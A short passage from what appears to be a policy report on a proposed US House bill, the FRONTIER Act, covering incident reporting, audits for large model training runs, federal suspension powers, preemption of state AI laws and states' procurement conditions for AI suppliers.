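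Congress may add requirements through the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make developers report incidents and undergo independent audits if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original text would stop states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk transparency. One of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants to preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original text would, however, let states set conditions for the AI they buy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*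 (2026). A state government could therefore ask its suppliers for a signed log of every change an owner requested, without waiting for Congress.
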